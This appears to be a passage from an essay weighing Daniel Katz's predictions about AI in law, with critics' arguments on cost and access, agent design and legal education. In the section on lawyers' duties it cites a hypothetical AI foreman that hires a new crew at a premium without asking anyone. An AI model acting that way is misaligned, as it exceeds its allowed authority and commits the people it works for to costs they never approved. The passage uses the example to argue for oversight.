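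## Predictions for legal practice and legal education

A model that misses a quarter of its bar questions needs someone to catch the mistakes, and Katz's predictions for legal practice assume that a person will do this. In March 2023, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Illinois Tech that AI would not replace lawyers but would change their jobs much sooner than many expected. He said a lawyer should never use these tools without oversight, "but a person using this has a jetpack now."

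Katz compared language models with Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal research databases. Lawyers who use those "still have to stand behind the use of the tool", and he wanted the same for AI. The comparison understates the checking involved. Unlike a database, a language model can invent a case, so a lawyer first has to confirm that the case is real.

Katz was impatient with people who thought such errors ruled the technology out. In his January 2023 interview for *Cutting through the noise*, he called it "a bit of a Rorschach inkblot test", in which some people saw new possibilities and others listed what it couldn't do. In May he told the legal technology site Artificial Lawyer, in *Generative AI + The Law (Part 2)* (2023), "There is no system with a zero-error rate," and added that this was true of the law too. He also said that people should stop thinking zero-shot questions would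 be enough and should work in a sequence of steps. His best-known result, on the bar exam, came from zero-shot questions, so he was recommending a more careful method for real work than he had used in that test.

AI has not replaced lawyers so far, and Krajelis (2026) reports in *The rise of the legal engineer* that some are finding a new career in AI. Katz gave no date, so three years without mass replacement only mildly supports his prediction. His claim about speed looks weaker. He later told the Financial Times that law firms had gone from "Fomo" (fear of missing out) to "Fud" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

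### Jobs, firms and takeovers

Katz made his most specific predictions about the legal business in May 2023, in the first part of the same interview, Artificial Lawyer's *'It's a New Era for Legal Tech'*. Most of the wording is the interviewer Richard Tromans's summary, so the details may not exactly match what Katz said.

According to the summary, people stuck doing the same repetitive legal tasks "won't last". The evidence on this is mostly about expectations. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2024 Thomson Reuters report in which 42% of legal professionals expected to spend more time on work requiring judgment over the next five years. It also quotes a bar association's worry that AI will displace younger lawyers, but neither source measures actual job losses.

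Katz expected law firms to adapt and prosper. The largest have at least kept raising their prices. The median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1% more than the year before. Some have also adopted AI widely. White & Case, a large international firm, has its own chatbot and has given the whole firm access to Legora, a legal AI product. But high fees are poor evidence that AI helped the firms, because fees were rising before ChatGPT and Curl and colleagues attribute them to competition for the best lawyers.

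Katz's most accurate prediction was about takeovers. In January he said that established legal technology companies would buy generative AI companies, because building the technology themselves risked wasting time and money. In May he expected many more such deals. In June 2023 Thomson Reuters announced that it would buy Casetext, which employed two of his co-authors on the GPT-4 paper, for $650 million.

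He also said that many of the language models of May 2023 would "be gone in two years". Eight months later, OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 he had tested on the bar exam.

Other forecasts are harder to check. Katz said he would be "very concerned" if he ran a company whose product was a plug-in for Microsoft Word, but he said the danger depended on whether Microsoft excluded outside developers. He thought alternative legal service providers, which do high-volume work such as contract review, were in a good position because they had "a big pile of work that is amenable to these tools". He did not say how much they would gain, or by when.

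The summary also includes a prediction from May 2023 that people will need to review more text as it becomes cheaper to generate. Katz took this as a reason why lawyers would need AI. The added review is also a reason to doubt that AI will improve access to law by making lawyers' services cheaper.

### The force-multiplier argument

In the GPT-4 paper, Katz and colleagues looked beyond the convenience of lawyers to the people who go without legal help. Their case for AI as a force multiplier has five steps:

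1. Many people and organizations have legal needs that nobody meets.
2. They go without help because the law is complex and lawyers cost too much.
3. Language models can now handle legal language.
4. A lawyer who supervises a model can therefore do more work with the same effort.
5. Legal help can then become cheaper and reach more people.

Katz gave the background to the third step in *Cutting through the noise*. He said that language is "core to law" and that earlier software handled it badly. He called those systems, including the ones he had built, "medium-good at best". If language was the main obstacle, a model that reads and writes well removes it.

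Bar exam results give some support to that third step, although the exam is a weak measure of legal work. They provide no evidence for the last two steps, which depend on how lawyers spend their time and what clients pay for.

### Why better AI may not make law cheaper

Justin Curl is a Harvard law student, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton. They accept that millions of people cannot afford legal help, but claim that advanced AI will not, by default, get clients the results they want for less money. They identify three obstacles: rules on who may practice law, opponents who also use AI, and the need for human involvement. Most of their argument would hold even if AI became very good at legal tasks.

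**Rules on who may practice.** State laws forbid anyone without a law license to apply the law to another person's particular situation. Curl and colleagues illustrate the effect with debt collection. More than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a check-box form for responding, but defendants filling it out must decide whether to invoke "laches", a defense based on the other side's unreasonable delay.

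The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to protect them from the licensing rules. Upsolve won an injunction, but an appeals court threw it out because the judge had applied the wrong First Amendment test. The same rules could restrict a free AI tool for the form.

This obstacle casts doubt on the fifth step, from more productive lawyers to wider access. It is less of a problem for Katz's version than for a chatbot that advises the public directly, because he wants a licensed lawyer to supervise. But his version still includes the cost of that lawyer. Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which keeps out large companies that could spread the cost of billing, marketing and administration over many clients.

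States can change these rules. Arizona dropped its restrictions on ownership and fee-sharing, and the number of businesses it had authorized grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah also opened its market but later tightened its entry requirements, and the number of authorized businesses there fell from 39 to 11. Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total.

Clients pay for outcomes, such as a good settlement, and an outcome often depends on having better lawyers than the other side. If AI lets both sides write twice as many motions, each client may pay for more work and end up no better off. This is another objection to the fifth step, because cheaper tasks need not mean a cheaper result. It also challenges the second step's account of why lawyers cost so much. On this view, complexity and rivalry between the parties both drive up the bill.

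Curl and colleagues draw a parallel with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them to demand from opponents or overwhelm them with. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page eventually shown at trial. Among Fortune 200 companies, average spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too limited to say how far digitization was responsible.

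Katz himself describes much the same mechanism in his prediction about text that is cheap to produce. If AI produces more text and clients have to pay someone to review it, the cost of that review will offset some of the savings expected under the force-multiplier argument. Merger agreements had already grown from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, before language models could draft them.

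The objection is strongest for lawsuits between well-funded companies. It hardly applies to writing a will, which involves no opponent, and it is weaker where one side currently has no help. Someone who would otherwise ignore a debt lawsuit gains a lot from any competent response, even if the collector has better software. The force-multiplier argument is about people in that position. But collectors could use AI to file more suits, so the overall effect is uncertain.

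Even if drafting costs nothing, judges still have to decide cases and clients still have to understand their contracts. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all US funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, into the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%.

This obstacle is a problem for the fourth step. A lawyer with a model can do more work only until reading and checking fill the day, and after that a faster model makes no difference. Curl and colleagues admit that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgment. Katz shares that wish, at least for lawyers, so the oversight that makes his proposal safer also limits how much more work it lets them do.

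They do allow that AI could cut prices without doing any legal work. In a 2017 survey, lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an average eight-hour day. Much of the rest went on finding clients, administration and chasing payment. If software freed a quarter of the other 6.4 hours and lawyers filled that time with paying clients, their paid hours would double. Katz made a similar point in January 2023, when he said people were interested in using GPT for administrative tasks so that they "would have more time for valuable tasks". This may be the most promising form of his argument, because it needs no change in licensing rules and doesn't give opposing parties a reason to produce more documents.

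Neither side has shown how AI has affected the price of a legal result. Curl and colleagues rely mostly on the effects of earlier technology, while Katz and colleagues rely mostly on what models can do. Their positions are closer than they appear, since Katz and colleagues argue that AI can widen access and Curl and colleagues argue that it won't do so without reform.

### The 2026 book on AI agents

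AI systems are harder to supervise when they can act as well as answer questions. *Agentic AI in Law and Finance* (Katz, Bommarito and Bommarito, January 2026) addresses this problem in three parts, which cover what AI agents are, how to design them and how to govern them.

Katz and his co-authors wrote the book with the help of AI. He says in Molander's *Chicago-Kent Professor Daniel Martin Katz Co-Authors New Book* that it took a few months, while he had edited only one other book in the past five years. They still had to outline the ideas, add a lot of content and rewrite some of the AI's output. Katz offers this as an example of "the art of the possible". It is only one example, though, and editing a collection of other people's chapters differs from writing a book with two regular collaborators.

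The book defines an agent by what it does. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), who borrow the definition for their *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, explain that a system needs three properties to count as a minimal agent:

- **Goal:** it pursues an objective.
- **Perception:** it receives information from its environment.
- **Action:** it can affect that environment.

Three more make it a full agentic system:

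- **Iteration:** it repeats the cycle of perceiving and acting.
- **Adaptation:** it changes its behavior in response to feedback.
- **Termination:** it has a defined point at which to stop.

A program that reads an incoming contract and files it in the right folder would meet the first three conditions. A system that searches for cases, reads them, improves its search and stops when it has answered the question would meet all six.

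Buyers can use the definition to test a vendor's claim that a product is an agent. A chatbot that only answers questions about a firm's documents cannot act on anything, so it is not an agent under this definition. Liu and colleagues, however, relax the rule for such assistants and count them as minimally agentic.

The design chapter, *How to Design an AI Agent* (2025), opens its abstract with "Agents are not magic; they are architecture." It organizes agent design around ten questions. Four cover inputs: what triggers the agent, how it interprets its instructions, what it can perceive and what it remembers. Three cover execution: how it plans, what it delegates and which tools it can use. Three cover safety: when it stops, when it hands a decision to a person and who governs it.

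Each answer involves a tradeoff. A longer memory, for instance, could save a lawyer from repeating instructions, but it could also carry one client's secrets into another client's work. According to the chapter, these choices determine what an agent can do, how reliably it performs and how it fails, so the ten questions can also serve as a checklist for evaluating a product. They can't replace testing the product on real work, because the answers might all be sensible and the agent could still get the law wrong.

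### Duties that lawyers cannot delegate

The safety questions matter so much in law because lawyers remain responsible for the tasks they delegate. The American Bar Association's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover the supervision of other lawyers and of assistants. An article in the National Law Review argues that the licensed lawyer stays accountable whether the assistant is a junior colleague or an AI agent.

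The article illustrates the danger with an AI foreman on a building site. The foreman is told to pour a foundation by Friday, but learns that the concrete truck can't come until Monday. Without asking anyone, it hires a new crew at a 50% premium to meet the deadline. The instructions were clear, but nobody had limited what the foreman could do to carry them out.

A legal agent could likewise send an email or change a court filing before the responsible lawyer has seen it, and checking afterward may be too late. To meet the duty, the lawyer has to set limits in advance, make the agent stop and ask when it reaches them, and be able to see what it has done. Katz says more generally in Molander's article that when a system acts autonomously, "you want to have controls over it".

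The book's approach is more flexible than Katz's early remarks might suggest. Its governance chapter proposes matching oversight to each system's risk, according to the book's companion site, AI for Law and Finance. The site defines "human in the loop" strictly, as a person approving every significant action before the agent takes it. It recommends such approval for high-stakes, irreversible actions, but notes that requiring it limits how much work gets done.

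This partly answers the objection that human involvement slows everything down, since people can spend their time on the riskiest decisions. But it works only if someone sorts the decisions correctly beforehand, and that person might have mistaken hiring a crew for a routine part of the foreman's job.

### Building legal software on the spot

Katz extends the idea of agents in a talk on "spot fabrication", in which he claims that lawyers can now build their own tools in minutes. In the outline posted by Hack the Law, a University of Cambridge program on AI and law, he argues that software is becoming "something you summon, not something you buy". He expects this to help practitioners a great deal and disrupt many software companies.

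This is a change of emphasis from January 2023, when Katz called the idea that GPT would end the need for dedicated legal technology "not reasonable" and expected established companies to buy what they lacked. He now expects some of their customers to build it themselves. Both could happen, since a firm might make a small tool for one case and still pay for a research database. But the second prediction is worse for companies that sell simple tools.

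Stanford University's *Students hack their way to award-winning copyright tool* (2026) describes a hackathon team of four, including two law students, that built an AI copyright tool called Warhol in 12 hours. The tool won a prize and has drawn interest from the industry. That is fast, but it still took hours rather than minutes. A prototype that impresses judges also needs more work before a lawyer can rely on it for a client. A lawyer who builds a tool alone has no vendor to test or fix it, so the duty to supervise would cover the software as well as its output.

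### What law schools should teach

Katz has worked on legal education for much longer than on language models. Before moving to Chicago-Kent College of Law, he co-founded the ReInvent Law Laboratory at Michigan State, which combined law with programming, design and entrepreneurship. His Chicago-Kent profile describes his "polytechnic approach" to teaching law, which brings in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He teaches traditional subjects such as civil procedure as well as legal analytics, electronic discovery, legal technology and project management.

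In 2014 Katz published *The MIT School of Law? A Perspective on Legal Education in the 21st Century* in the Illinois Law Review. He has said little publicly about how law schools should change because of language models, and only in general terms. He has said that lawyers need to learn to use the tools "to maximum efficacy", and that both lawyers and the public need to know more about agents.

In the outline of his talk, Katz predicts demand for "new literacies for lawyers" but doesn't list them. One possibility is "architectural literacy", which the book's design chapter defines as understanding how an agent works well enough to connect its technical design with a lawyer's professional duties. A lawyer with that knowledge could ask where an agent stops and when it calls for help. This fits Katz's other views, but he hasn't said it is what he meant.

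Main (2026) warns in *Can law schools learn from computer science programs* that graduates without AI training will face a "readiness gap" when they encounter AI tools at work. *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) sets out the University of Chicago Law School's plan. The school has added AI to its first-year research and writing program, and its students build tools meant to improve access to justice in an AI Lab. It also wants to protect teaching and assessment from AI so that students learn to think critically without it.

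Junior lawyers have traditionally learned to spot errors by doing a lot of routine work of the kind Katz expects machines to take over. Yet his approach depends on having lawyers who can tell when the machine is wrong. Law schools may have to provide some of the practice that junior lawyers used to get in their first years on the job, and Katz has not said publicly how they should do it.
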